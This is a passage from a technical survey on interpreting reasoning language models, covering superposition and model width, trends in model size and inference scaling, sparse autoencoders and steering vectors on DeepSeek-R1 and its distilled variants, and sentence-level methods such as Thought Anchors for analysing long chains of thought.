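The width rule from the previous section implies that dictionaries for a model with a tenth of the parameters take roughly 4.6 times less compute. But the model is also about 2.2 times narrower, so each dimension has to hold about 2.2 times as many features.

Real models don't follow the rule exactly. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found that parameter count in the Chinchilla models grew as width to the power 2.52, where the rule assumes 3. It also reported that developers going from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters seem mainly to have added layers. Mixture-of-experts models can grow without becoming wider or deeper. The table repeats the calculation for each case, holding the number of features and dictionary entries constant.

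| What the tenfold larger model has more of | Dictionary compute saved by using the smaller model | Features per dimension in the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Width and layers, in proportion | 4.6 times | 2.2 times as many |
| Width and layers, as in Chinchilla | 4.0 times | 2.5 times as many |
| Layers only | 10 times | The same |
| Experts only | None | The same |

The packing problem arises only if the smaller model is also narrower. If the developer removes layers instead, interpretability researchers get the full benefit of the tenfold reduction, but the model can do fewer consecutive steps of computation before it has to output a token.

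### Does denser packing make features harder to recover?

Liu and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on width. They trained toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, but controlled the amount of superposition by changing how strongly training pulled weights towards zero. In networks with a lot of superposition, error fell roughly in proportion to 1/width, because the squared overlap between directions shrinks at that rate.

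They found the same pattern in four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They examined each model's output matrix, which has one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The mean squared overlap between these directions again fell roughly as 1/width, so a model that is 2.2 times narrower should have about 2.2 times the squared overlap. In the earlier example with 300 active features, narrowing the model from 8,192 dimensions to about 3,800 would raise the typical error from 0.19 to about 0.28 of the signal. A threshold can still remove most of this error, but it will also remove more of the weakly active features.

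Liu and colleagues also suggest that training methods which encourage superposition could help small models match larger ones. A developer who wants a cheap model that reasons well would then have a commercial reason to make its features overlap more. But the paper's measurements can't show how many features such a model has, because they treat each token as a feature. Vocabulary size doesn't have to change with model size, though the number of concepts might.

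How much overlap matters also depends on the method used to recover the features. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single linear map that can recover every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number active at once. Sparse optimisation, which searches for a small set of features that explains the vector, can succeed with a width proportional to that number, apart from a logarithmic factor. An SAE's encoder is one linear map followed by a threshold, so it is closer to the linear case. Researchers might be able to read a densely packed model with a better decoder, but this would take more computation per token.

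In both results, the required width depends mainly on how many features are active at once and much less on the total number stored, which weakens the original packing argument. A smaller model with the same features is considerably harder to read only if it also uses as many of them per token as the larger model does. A model that writes out its intermediate steps might use fewer. Researchers could test this by training dictionaries on a reasoning model and on a larger model that answers directly, then comparing how many active entries per token each needs to reach the same error.

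A narrow model is also limited in how much it can compute with the features it represents. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that, for certain families of simple logical tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute every task in the family than a single layer needs to store the answers. A small model may therefore be unable to match a larger one within a forward pass, even if it can represent all the same features. Writing down intermediate results is one way around this limit.

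### What a model can derive and what it must store

To multiply 37 by 48, a model that answers immediately has to compute 1,480 and 296 and add them, all within one pass. A model that writes "1,480" first can read it back later, and at each step it needs only the features for that step. But neither model can work out the year National Pingtung University of Education was founded. Each must either have the date, 1940, stored in its weights or look it up.

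That question comes from a test of 1,400 obscure facts that Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used to estimate the size of closed models. Earlier research had found that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy on Li's test rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. By one much-cited estimate, the number of parameters needed for a given score on reasoning benchmarks halved every three and a half months over roughly the same period.

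Li also compared 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped in 18 of them and raised the average score by 2.3 points, whereas a tenfold increase in size would raise it by 16. It helped most with moderately obscure facts and made no difference to the most obscure ones. Li's explanation is that reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it has stored but doesn't add new ones. The Qwen results described earlier show the same contrast between mathematics and general knowledge.

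So the assumption that two models of equal ability have the same number of features is doubtful where those features represent facts. If the number of features fell tenfold along with the parameters, each dimension of the smaller model would hold 4.6 times fewer features, and by the table in the previous section its dictionaries would take about 200 times less compute. A tenfold drop is an extreme case, because a model may store a fact as a connection between existing features rather than as a separate direction, and a smaller model still needs features for grammar, common concepts and the ordinary steps of arithmetic and programming. Still, a small reasoning model could be easier to interpret partly because it stores fewer facts.

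Such a model would not be equally able in every respect. Some studies suggest that very small models lack rare skills. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites a finding that models below a critical size can't learn rare and complex tasks even from unlimited data, because common tasks use up their capacity.

### How much training can longer reasoning replace?

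Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote the analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated that a tenfold cut in training compute must be offset by about 25 times as much inference compute, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. In the main example, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on a test of graduate-level science, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. That is a 14-fold increase, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is smaller than the estimate. Both figures fall within the range of one to two orders of magnitude that earlier researchers had proposed.

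If the exchange rate held over the hundredfold drop in training compute from using a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the text, the smaller model would need 200 to 600 times as many tokens to match the larger one. For a researcher who wanted to run dictionaries over the complete answer, the extra tokens would outweigh the compute saved by using a smaller model many times over.

The exchange rate probably doesn't hold that far. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped improving beyond some number of tokens in every half-year period examined, and that models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget. The larger of OpenAI's two open models from 2025, gpt-oss-120b, took about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b and beat it at every reasoning-effort setting. Which model gained more from each additional token depended on the test. On SciCode, a test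 of scientific programming, each additional token helped the larger model about five times as much as the smaller one, but on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more per token.

Developers seem to have obtained small, capable models largely by training them longer. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the typical model's size relative to the Chinchilla recommendation has shrunk by about 42% a year. But the recommended size keeps rising. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that frontier training compute has grown five times a year since 2020, and under the Chinchilla laws the ideal number of parameters grows as the square root of compute, or about 2.2 times a year. Together, the two trends imply that models grow by roughly 30% a year in absolute terms. This estimate is rough because the trends come from different samples of models, but it shows how models can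 be small for their training budget and still get bigger.

### Frontier models grew again

Erdil had expected models to stop shrinking, because the switch to the Chinchilla laws could happen only once, demand was unlikely to jump so sharply again, and better hardware would make larger models affordable. Erdil also expected larger models to benefit more from long reasoning, because small ones may lose coherence over a long text or miss the patterns needed to solve a hard problem. Erdil gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

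Published sizes of Chinese models show the return to growth most clearly. DeepSeek-R1, the open reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. By August 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 had 3.5 trillion, according to 钛媒体's technology article *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*. These two models are four to five times the size of R1 and came about a year and a half later, and developers were scaling inference throughout that period.

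The sizes of closed American models are much less certain. Li estimates from GPT-5.5's score on obscure facts that the OpenAI model knows as much as an open model with 4.7 trillion parameters (90% interval 1.5 to 15 trillion). The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11 trillion). An earlier version of Li's paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a 2026 replication, traced much of that figure to an undocumented scoring rule that raised small models' scores, and to questions with ambiguous or wrong answers. After correcting both problems, the replicators got 1.5 trillion, which they took as evidence that the method was fragile, not as the model's true size. Li has since changed the scoring and removed 89 questions. The replicators confirmed, under every variation they tried, that knowledge at a fixed size had not improved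 over time.

Li's test also casts some doubt on Erdil's estimate that GPT-4o is eight times smaller than GPT-4. GPT-4o scored 65.4% and GPT-4 scored 68.6%. A model eight times smaller should have scored about 14 points lower, while a drop of 3 points corresponds to a model only 1.6 times smaller. Both scores are uncertain enough that Erdil's estimate could still be right, but the two methods give clearly different estimates.

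Information about OpenAI's newest generation is mainly rumour. 凤凰网's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a leak, put GPT-6 at about 10 trillion parameters. According to the report, OpenAI built every model from o1 to GPT-5.5 on a base from the time of GPT-4o, adding reinforcement learning and inference, before it returned to much larger pre-training runs. If so, inference scaling replaced parameter scaling at OpenAI for about two years. Li's results for GPT-5.5 don't fit this account well. The model scored 10 points above the versions just before it and gave different wrong answers, as a newly trained model would.

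Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reports that, according to the market research firm Omdia, frontier models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold in the two years before. This appears to contradict the whole picture, but the starting point may explain part of the difference, since researchers had already trained experimental mixture-of-experts models with more than a trillion parameters by 2021. A five-year average would also hide a fall in 2024 followed by a recovery.

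How models have grown matters more for interpretability than their total parameter counts. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers and vectors of about 16,000 numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model from 2026, has four times as many parameters, but only 61 layers and vectors of about 7,000 numbers. With the same number of entries per layer, dictionaries for V4 Pro would take just over a fifth as much compute as dictionaries for Llama. But Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's knowledge depends more on its total parameters than on the ones active for each token. If features increased in proportion to total parameters, V4 Pro would have about nine times as many per dimension as Llama. The worry about dense packing may therefore apply better to the giant mixture-of-experts models of 2026 than to the small reasoning models that prompted it.

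### Where the gains come from

Even if models have grown, most of their recent improvement could still come from longer reasoning. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, holds roughly this view. In OpenAI's charts for o1, using 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about a third to two thirds. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer chains of thought, and that much of the cost of future progress will recur every time someone uses a model.

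Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes how much of the growth in inference should count as inference scaling. A model will write more tokens for a programming project that takes a person two days than for one that takes an hour, even if it is no less efficient. The post counts growth as inference scaling only when a model uses more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models completing larger tasks at a similar relative cost, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is an informed judgement, since the graphs in the post use invented data.

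Ruiloba Portilla's data give each side some support. When given the same number of tokens, newer models score higher than older ones, which longer reasoning can't explain. But newer models can also generally use more tokens before their scores level off. One case in SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* fits Redwood's view. Anthropic's Mythos may cost five times as much per token as its smaller Opus model, but it solves the same problem with fewer tokens, which offsets much of the difference in cost.

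If a model improves at a fixed number of tokens, researchers have to explain more capable individual forward passes, and a dictionary trained on the older model may miss what changed. If the gain comes from a longer chain of thought, the individual passes may be much the same as before. Larger tasks also produce longer transcripts, whether or not the cost of using the model has risen relative to that of a person.

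These two kinds of gain also reinforce each other. One response to the early optimism about small models was that a company may value a model like o1 mostly as a source of training data. When the model finds a correct answer after many false starts, the developer can delete the false starts and train the next model on what remains. That model may then reach the answer in a few steps, or immediately. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a similar way, by searching through possible moves and training its network to predict what the search would choose. The developer can also use the same data to train a larger model.

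Retraining of this kind would undo part of the advantage of a model that derives things in text. Steps that people could read in one generation would become computation inside the forward passes of the next, where researchers need dictionaries or probes to find them. Ruiloba Portilla judged that the conditions for such a loop were in place by August 2026. The cost of reaching a given score on one broad set of benchmarks was falling by a median factor of 73 a year, which makes long, high-quality reasoning cheap to produce in bulk. Researchers can't tell from public data on model scores and prices how much of this reasoning developers feed back into training.

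## 2025: applying dictionary learning to reasoning models

Because DeepSeek published R1's weights, outside researchers could record the activations of a strong reasoning model. The company also released smaller dense models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that it had trained to imitate R1's written reasoning. Much of the later research used these distilled models because the full R1 is difficult to run.

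### Sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek-R1

The interpretability company Goodfire trained dictionaries on the full R1 model, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes two SAEs, one trained on a custom reasoning dataset and the other on OpenR1-Math, a large set of mathematical reasoning. The release page, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, lists a file whose name suggests that the SAEs read layer 37. Running R1 at scale was an engineering challenge, and Goodfire used its own inference software to do it.

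The SAEs learned entries for behaviours typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, in which the model drops one approach and tries another. Goodfire then steered R1 by adding an entry's direction to the activations while the model generated text. Amplifying an entry for division made R1 divide instead of multiply when asked "What is 1024 times 2?", and amplifying one labelled "Answer Quickly" shortened its reasoning.

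Steering R1 from the first token of its response had no effect. It worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and Goodfire hypothesizes that the model effectively treats this opening as part of the prompt.

Strong steering also affected R1 differently from ordinary models, which become fixated on the amplified concept and then incoherent. With some features, R1 first returned to its original behaviour and became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire suspects that R1 detects its own confusion and corrects for it, which would make it harder to suppress behaviours such as dishonesty by editing features. But the company hadn't studied either effect systematically and reported individual examples, not benchmark scores.

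### Searching for reasoning features

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues looked for such features more methodically in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They trained an SAE with 65,536 entries on layer 19, using 1 billion tokens, half from ordinary chats and half from R1's reasoning. With about 85 entries active per token, the SAE explained 84.2% of the variance.

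To choose candidates, the team compared R1's reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems and picked ten words that R1 used unusually often and that signal doubt or a change of direction. They scored each entry by its share of the dictionary's total activity near those words, from two tokens before to three after, compared with its share elsewhere. The score also favoured entries that responded to many of the ten words over those that responded to one. The researchers examined the 200 highest-scoring entries and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

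They then steered the model with each of the 46 entries, adding the entry's direction at twice its maximum natural strength. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, nine entries raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little effect, and eight lowered it by up to four points. They ran further tests on the nine best and on entry 3942, which shortened the reasoning. For three of these ten entries, the table gives average length and accuracy by majority vote over four answers. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

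| Entry amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3%, 12,400 tokens | 93.2%, 3,900 tokens | 50.0%, 7,900 tokens |
| 61104 | 66.7%, 12,000 tokens | 95.0%, 3,600 tokens | 53.0%, 7,500 tokens |
| 16778 | 56.7%, 14,100 tokens | 94.0%, 4,700 tokens | 51.0%, 9,000 tokens |
| 3942 | 56.7%, 11,100 tokens | 93.0%, 3,400 tokens | 46.5%, 6,700 tokens |

These gains are weaker evidence than they look. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the largest improvement amounts to four more correct answers. The team also chose the nine entries by their scores on MATH-500, where a few of 46 entries would probably gain half a point by chance. The most helpful entry, 61104, slightly shortened the reasoning on all three tests, which doesn't fit the idea that reasoning features help by making the model think longer.

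Researchers can also steer models without a dictionary. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared 100 of R1's reasoning chains with 100 answers from GPT-4o and chose four behaviours that set R1 apart: backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing examples and recalling knowledge. GPT-4o then labelled these behaviours in the distilled models' answers to 500 tasks. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the activations where it occurred, including the token just before it began, and subtracted the average over all the text. They used the layer where the resulting vector had the largest estimated effect on the next token, avoiding early layers where it mostly reflected particular words.

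On 50 new tasks, adding a behaviour's vector made that behaviour more common, and subtracting the vector made it rarer, in all three distilled models tested. Responses were limited to 1,000 tokens. The experiment shows that a single direction can control a visible reasoning habit, but not whether the habit helps, because it did not measure whether the answers were correct.

### What reasoning training adds to a base model

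A reasoning model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the reasoning model's improvement over the base model they could reproduce using skills the base model already had.

The researchers first trained a very small SAE for each reasoning model, using activations averaged over each sentence. Its dictionary had only 5 to 15 entries, so each entry had to represent a broad type of reasoning step. A language model named the types from example sentences. When the researchers retrained one of these SAEs from different random starting points, 93% of its entries matched across runs, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs.

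For each type of step, they then trained a steering vector for the base model. They ran the base model on the reasoning model's text and found the positions where the two models predicted different next tokens. The SAE assigned each of these positions to a type, and they trained that type's vector so that adding it made the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's token. They also trained a small network to set how strongly to apply the vector.

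The finished hybrid runs both models together. When they predict the same next token, the hybrid outputs it. When their predictions differ, the SAE selects a type of step from the reasoning model's activations, and the base model generates the next token with the matching vector added. The base model therefore generates all the text, and the reasoning model determines when to steer it and towards which type of step.

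Venhoff and colleagues built hybrids for nine pairs of base and reasoning models, tested them on three sets of mathematics problems, and measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models each hybrid closed. For four reasoning models trained purely by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap on average, with steering on only 5% to 12% of tokens. The 32-billion-parameter base model in this group scored 69.5% on school mathematics, its hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. The paper reports that hybrids for distilled models closed about 11% of the gap, but its detailed scores average about 8% for the four distilled pairs. The average reaches 11% only when QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, is included.

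Control experiments on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs showed that both the vectors and the choice between them mattered. The full method closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing the type of step at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and random vectors made the base model perform worse than with no steering. Steering at random positions badly degraded the smaller hybrid but still closed 28% of the gap for the larger one.

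The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. This makes sense because reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own successful attempts, whereas distillation trains a model to copy a teacher that may reason in ways the model never learned.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weaker for larger models and harder problems. On the two harder sets of problems, the hybrids for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models closed only 49% to 60% of the gap. Choosing when to act is also a large part of solving a problem, and the hybrid relies on a complete reasoning model running alongside it to make that choice. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models may be partly due to the limits of their vectors. The result for QwQ-32B, about 20%, is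 most relevant to the largest systems, because R1 was also trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning.

### Can researchers reuse a base model's dictionary?

If reasoning training mostly changes when a model uses existing skills, a dictionary trained on the base model might also work for the reasoning models built from it. Researchers would then save the compute needed to train a new dictionary for each model.

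In tests, dictionaries trained on base models have transferred well to chat models. Lieberum and colleagues applied Gemma Scope dictionaries from the base version of Gemma 2 9B to 1,024 responses by its chat version. Replacing the chat model's activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions hurt its predictions almost as little as using dictionaries trained on the chat model. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports a similar result for the 2-billion-parameter model, where the added prediction error was 0.863 for the base version and 0.886 for the chat version. That test used ordinary web text, though. Chat training also changes a model's output less than training it to reason for thousands of tokens. And a dictionary can reconstruct activations well but still lose the information a researcher wants, as the experiment on harmful prompts showed.

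Galichin and colleagues looked for their 46 reasoning features in the base model. They trained an SAE on base Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary text, then continued its training in stages with reasoning text, with the reasoning model, or with both. They counted a feature as present if an entry in the SAE's dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. None of the features was present in the base model's dictionary. Adding only reasoning text produced 4% of them, switching only to the reasoning model produced none, and doing both produced 51% or 60%, depending on the order.

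So a base dictionary would miss these features. The test doesn't prove that the base model lacks them, because SAEs trained on the same model can learn different entries, and even the final stage missed 40% of features known to exist.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a more direct method to find a shared direction in the same pair of models. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, they ran base Llama on the reasoning model's text and computed a steering vector from the base model's activations 8 to 13 tokens before each case of backtracking. Adding this vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, about as effectively as a vector computed from the reasoning model's own activations. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and neither made the base model backtrack. The base model already represented something relevant, and training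 had connected it to a new behaviour. A base dictionary could therefore contain the right direction under a label unrelated to backtracking.

Another option is to keep the base model unchanged and train a dictionary only on what changed. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, did this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled reasoning version. At each of 28 layers, they added a small dictionary of 8,192 entries to the base model's feed-forward step and trained it to supply the difference between that step's output and the reasoning model's. On average, between 0.1 and 10 entries per layer were active on a token, compared with 20 to 200 in dictionaries that aren't limited to the difference. The combined model's responses were about as long as the reasoning model's, and it typically recovered 50% to 90% of the reasoning model's accuracy gain over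 the base model.

A language model classified a sample of 7,000 entries and found an obvious connection to reasoning in only 8.6%. Another 37% concerned mathematics, science or code, and about 48% looked like entries from any language model. Classifying entries by the texts that activate them is crude, but the result suggests that much of what this model learned from R1 was subject knowledge, and that researchers can study a reasoning model by adding a modest supplement to the base model's dictionary. This applies at least to the feed-forward steps, as the method leaves out changes to attention.

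### Does a "wait" feature track reasoning or the word?

Reasoning models write "wait" far more often than ordinary text does. A dictionary entry that detects only the word will therefore separate reasoning from other text very well, and steering with it may make the model write "wait" and continue for longer. Neither result would show that the entry represents the decision to reconsider.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, explain why SAEs might favour such entries. They split a reasoning activation into a constant cue, such as a trace of the word "wait", and a part of typical size b that varies over m directions because the same reasoning can take many forms. With a sparsity penalty λ, even an ideal dictionary recovers on average at most

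b² × 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√m / 2b

of the varying part's squared size. Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Suppose that the cue and the varying part both have size 1 and λ is 0.2. The penalty then subtracts 0.1 from every strength and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue shrinks only to 0.9. If the varying part is spread over 900 directions, it is typically about 0.03 in each, and the SAE recovers at most 0.3% of its squared size. With 100 directions, the limit is 48%. Real dictionaries have more entries than this model allows and could use some of them for common combinations, so the calculation identifies a risk without measuring how large it is.

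The experiments covered six models and 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, Ma and colleagues took the 100 entries whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most strongly associated with each entry into the web text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the entries responded at least weakly. In the seven main combinations of model and layer, each tested on two datasets, 23% to 66% of entries responded strongly.

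Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the remaining entries using the language model Gemini 3 Pro, which generated hypotheses about what each entry detected and wrote counterexamples. Some counterexamples were texts without reasoning that still activated the entry, and others were paraphrases of reasoning that no longer did. They classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

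The dictionaries they tested included the one that Galichin and colleagues had trained on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, in which 59% to 77% of the candidate features responded to inserted tokens. But they chose candidates by a different rule than Galichin and colleagues had used, so this was not a test of the 46 hand-picked features. Those features could well be more vulnerable, since the first step in finding them was to look near ten particular words.

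The test could also miss features involved in reasoning. A feature had to respond to reasoning in general, whatever the wording, so one that represented only a specific operation could fail. The texts were only 64 tokens long, so the test couldn't detect features that depend on earlier steps in a long argument. In a small steering experiment, none of three top candidates raised accuracy, but one reduced it on GPQA Diamond from 37.9% to 13.6%. That feature clearly affected the model, although strong steering can also do general damage. Ma and colleagues say that their results don't rule out reasoning information spread over many features.

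Hu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that much of the hesitation is a verbal habit, because they traced what produces it. In one example, their model correctly worked out that the answer to a problem was 70 and then wrote "Wait". The word came mainly from entries that directly promote hesitation words and others that respond only to formatting tokens at the start of the conversation. They found no meaningful contribution from the number 70, and no entries for checking the result or expressing doubt.

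The team found and removed 5,623 such entries, 2.4% of the total. The model's use of "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 times per thousand tokens, and its responses became less than half as long. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four tests and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025, the hardest. Most of the hesitation was therefore unnecessary for most problems, but some may have helped with difficult ones.

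Other results show that some features connected with "wait" affect more than the word itself. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder, a dictionary shared between two models, on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. They selected the 50 features that most increased the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most reduced it. Amplifying many of the first group soon produced strings such as "WaitWait…". Features in the second group led the model to start again, express uncertainty or finish its answer. These observations came from steering a single example.

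The same team steered four entries on 100 problems from MATH-500, during the first 100 tokens of each response. Steering each entry made the typical response 21% to 45% longer. Accuracy stayed close to the original 81% for three entries and fell to 61% for the one that promoted "wait". Longer reasoning is therefore poor evidence that steering has improved it.

The backtracking vector from Ward and colleagues also passes one test of the objection, because it doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but" and so must work through later computation. Still, the researchers measured its effect mainly by counting "wait" and "hmm", and even random noise made "wait" more common. The vector was also active in many places where no backtracking followed, and the researchers concluded that it is only one part of the mechanism.

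One response to the objection is to train dictionaries on units longer than tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which cites Ma and colleagues, proposes SAEs that work on chunks of text. Venhoff and colleagues similarly use sentence-level SAEs in their hybrid experiments. Averaging over a sentence doesn't remove the influence of a word like "wait", but the hybrids test meaning better than activating examples do. If the categories reflected only wording, choosing the right one should not have mattered so much for getting correct answers.

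### What long outputs add to the cost

R1-Distill-Llama-8B generates about 12,400 tokens on a typical AIME problem. At four bytes per number, the activations from one layer fill about 200 megabytes, and those from all 32 layers fill 6.5 gigabytes. A direct answer of 32 tokens would fill half a megabyte per layer. Running the dictionary from Galichin and colleagues on one layer adds only about 3% to the model's computation. But with 85 active entries per token, it produces about a million activations for a single problem, and researchers then have to decide which of them matter.

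Researchers have often limited this cost by shortening the text. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) trained separate SAEs on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with and without its reasoning, using about 103,000 mathematics problems. The data with reasoning came to 108 million tokens and the data without it to 65 million, a surprisingly small difference. The researchers capped sequences at 1,024 tokens, and the reasoning data averages about 1,050 tokens per problem, so the cap probably cut off most of the reasoning. Galichin and colleagues also trained with a context of 1,024 tokens. Neither study trained on activations that the model computes after 10,000 tokens of its own reasoning.

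The training text also has to include reasoning. Web pages contain little of the self-correction common in chains of thought, and when Galichin and colleagues trained a dictionary on the reasoning model using only ordinary text, none of their 46 features appeared. Suitable text has to be generated by running a reasoning model at length, so each token takes more compute to obtain than a token of existing web text.

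Labelling entries is harder too, because the same token can serve different purposes at different points. *Oops, Wait* (2026) divides uses of "wait" by whether they come before or after the model's confidence in its answer jumps. Before the jump, the word usually introduces a new idea or a correction. Afterwards, it tends to introduce a check of an answer the model has already reached. A label based on short excerpts would miss this distinction.

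In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) measured how useful different token positions are. They had ordinary chat models write out solutions to school mathematics problems, then copied one token's activation vector from a solution into a run where the model had to answer directly. In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors from the first quarter of the solution led to the correct answer 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter. Vectors from verbs did so 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for numbers used in calculations.

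Researchers may also have to look for causes far from the token they want to explain. The formatting entries that Hu and colleagues found are active only around the start of the conversation, yet they help to produce "wait" thousands of tokens later. A researcher who examined only the activations at "wait" would miss them.

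## 2025 and 2026: explaining long chains of thought

Dictionaries, probes and steering vectors describe individual forward passes, but even a good description of every pass in a long chain of thought would not show which passes determined the answer. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that the field was badly neglecting this problem, given that most of the interesting behaviour of frontier models now involves reasoning.

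### Why methods for one forward pass don't carry over

The team's example is a model solving a mathematics problem. It writes 50 sentences on an approach that fails, then "Wait, I'm not too sure about that", then five sentences of checking. It proposes a different approach and writes 40 sentences that lead to the correct answer. After 15 more sentences of checking, it repeats the answer, ends its reasoning and replies to the user.

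Standard circuit analysis treats the text so far as fixed and explains how one forward pass produces the next token. Applied to the final reply, it would probably show only that the model copied the answer from its reasoning. A researcher could instead analyze the pass that first produces the answer, but that pass may only have combined the last two of the 40 sentences. The hard part may have been choosing the second approach, finding the mistake in the first, or writing "Wait" at all. It is also unclear which statement of the answer the model copied, because the final check could have been essential or a formality.

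Attribution graphs, which trace an output back through the layers to the features that contributed to it, don't solve this problem. The method depends on later layers never affecting earlier ones, which is true only within a single forward pass. A late layer helps choose a token, and that token then enters the first layer of the next pass. A feature that makes the model write "wait" and a feature that detects an earlier "wait" can therefore belong to the same circuit, connected by the written word. Every token also adds another pass, so the chain of steps becomes far too long to trace by hand.

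Sampling is another obstacle. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random. Many attribution methods use gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an earlier value changes very slightly. Gradients can't pass through the draw, because a drawn token can't change slightly. If the probability of "wait" rises from 30% to 31%, the model will usually write the same word it would have written anyway, but occasionally it will write a different one that changes the rest of the chain.

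Researchers can also edit the text and see what happens, but they have to decide what to do with the sentences after the edit. If they keep them, the model processes text it would not have written itself, known as off-policy text. If they let the model continue freely from the edit, it will probably take a completely different route, and the original sentences will no longer have matching ones to compare with.

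### Thought Anchors

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) made the problem smaller by analysing sentences instead of tokens. Bogdan and Macar note in a summary of the paper that a chain usually has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens, and that a sentence often makes a single claim.

"Thought Anchors" ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one of DeepSeek's distilled models, ten times on each of 1,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. It then picked ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because no sentence can make much difference to the result on a problem that the model always or never solves. For each of the ten, it used one correct and one incorrect chain of thought. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

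GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. About 33% carried out calculations, 20% recalled facts, 16% stated plans, and 14% expressed uncertainty or backtracked.

Earlier researchers had often measured a sentence's importance by stopping the chain of thought and making the model answer immediately. When Bogdan and colleagues did this before and after each sentence, calculations changed the answers most. But a calculation may follow almost inevitably from a plan stated 50 sentences earlier. When researchers stop the model right after it states the plan, it hasn't done the work yet and can't answer correctly, so this method misses the plan's importance.

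They therefore let the model finish. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations, or rollouts, that kept the sentence, and 100 that started just before it, so that the model had to write something in its place. The model often wrote nearly the same sentence again. To exclude those cases, they used a small language model to compare meanings and kept only rollouts in which the replacement was clearly different. They then compared the final answers:

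importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | S replaced by a different sentence) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ]

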